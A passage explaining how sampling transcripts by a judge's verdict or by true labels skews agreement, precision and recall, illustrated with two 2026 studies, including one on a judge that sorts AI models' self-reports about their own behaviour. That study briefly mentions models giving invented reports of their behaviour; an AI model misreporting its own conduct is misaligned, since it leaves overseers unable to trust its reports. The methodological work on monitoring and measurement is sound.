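Agreement is wrong in both samples because the laboratory chose the mix of transcripts over which it is averaged. Selecting by the judge's verdict preserves precision but makes the judge appear to find nearly every case, since people read every transcript it flagged but only a few that it passed. Selecting by the true label preserves sensitivity and specificity, but precision in the sample is 95%, even though five in six of the judge's flags outside the sample are false alarms. Restoring the weights in the first sample brings average agreement back to 96.6%.

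*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies this logic to a judge that sorts models' reports about their own behaviour. People checked a fixed quota of reports from each of the judge's categories, with 20 per method for invented reports and as few as 3 for some other categories. Accuracy would mostly reflect these quotas, so the paper instead reports precision and recall for each class, and uses weights where it needs an overall average. Sampling by quota does not bias precision, but it can bias recall unless recall is also weighted.

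Sampling by verdict quota also lets researchers estimate how likely each true label is given the judge's verdict, and use those rates to correct the count. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police incident logs, one person reviewed a substantial portion of a model's labels. The researchers estimated how often each label should change and applied those rates to the whole collection by simulation. The intervals were wide, particularly for the rarer kinds of vulnerability. Because the reviewer was checking labels the model had already assigned, the rates would understate the model's errors if the reviewer tended to accept those labels. Most of the corrections removed labels that the narrative didn't support, which suggests that this reviewer was willing to overrule the model.

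Oversampling gives the laboratory a risk score for every transcript, which could leak to the judge or to the people who label the transcripts. Neither should see the score, even in a folder name. Pinterest uses its score only to choose which items to sample.
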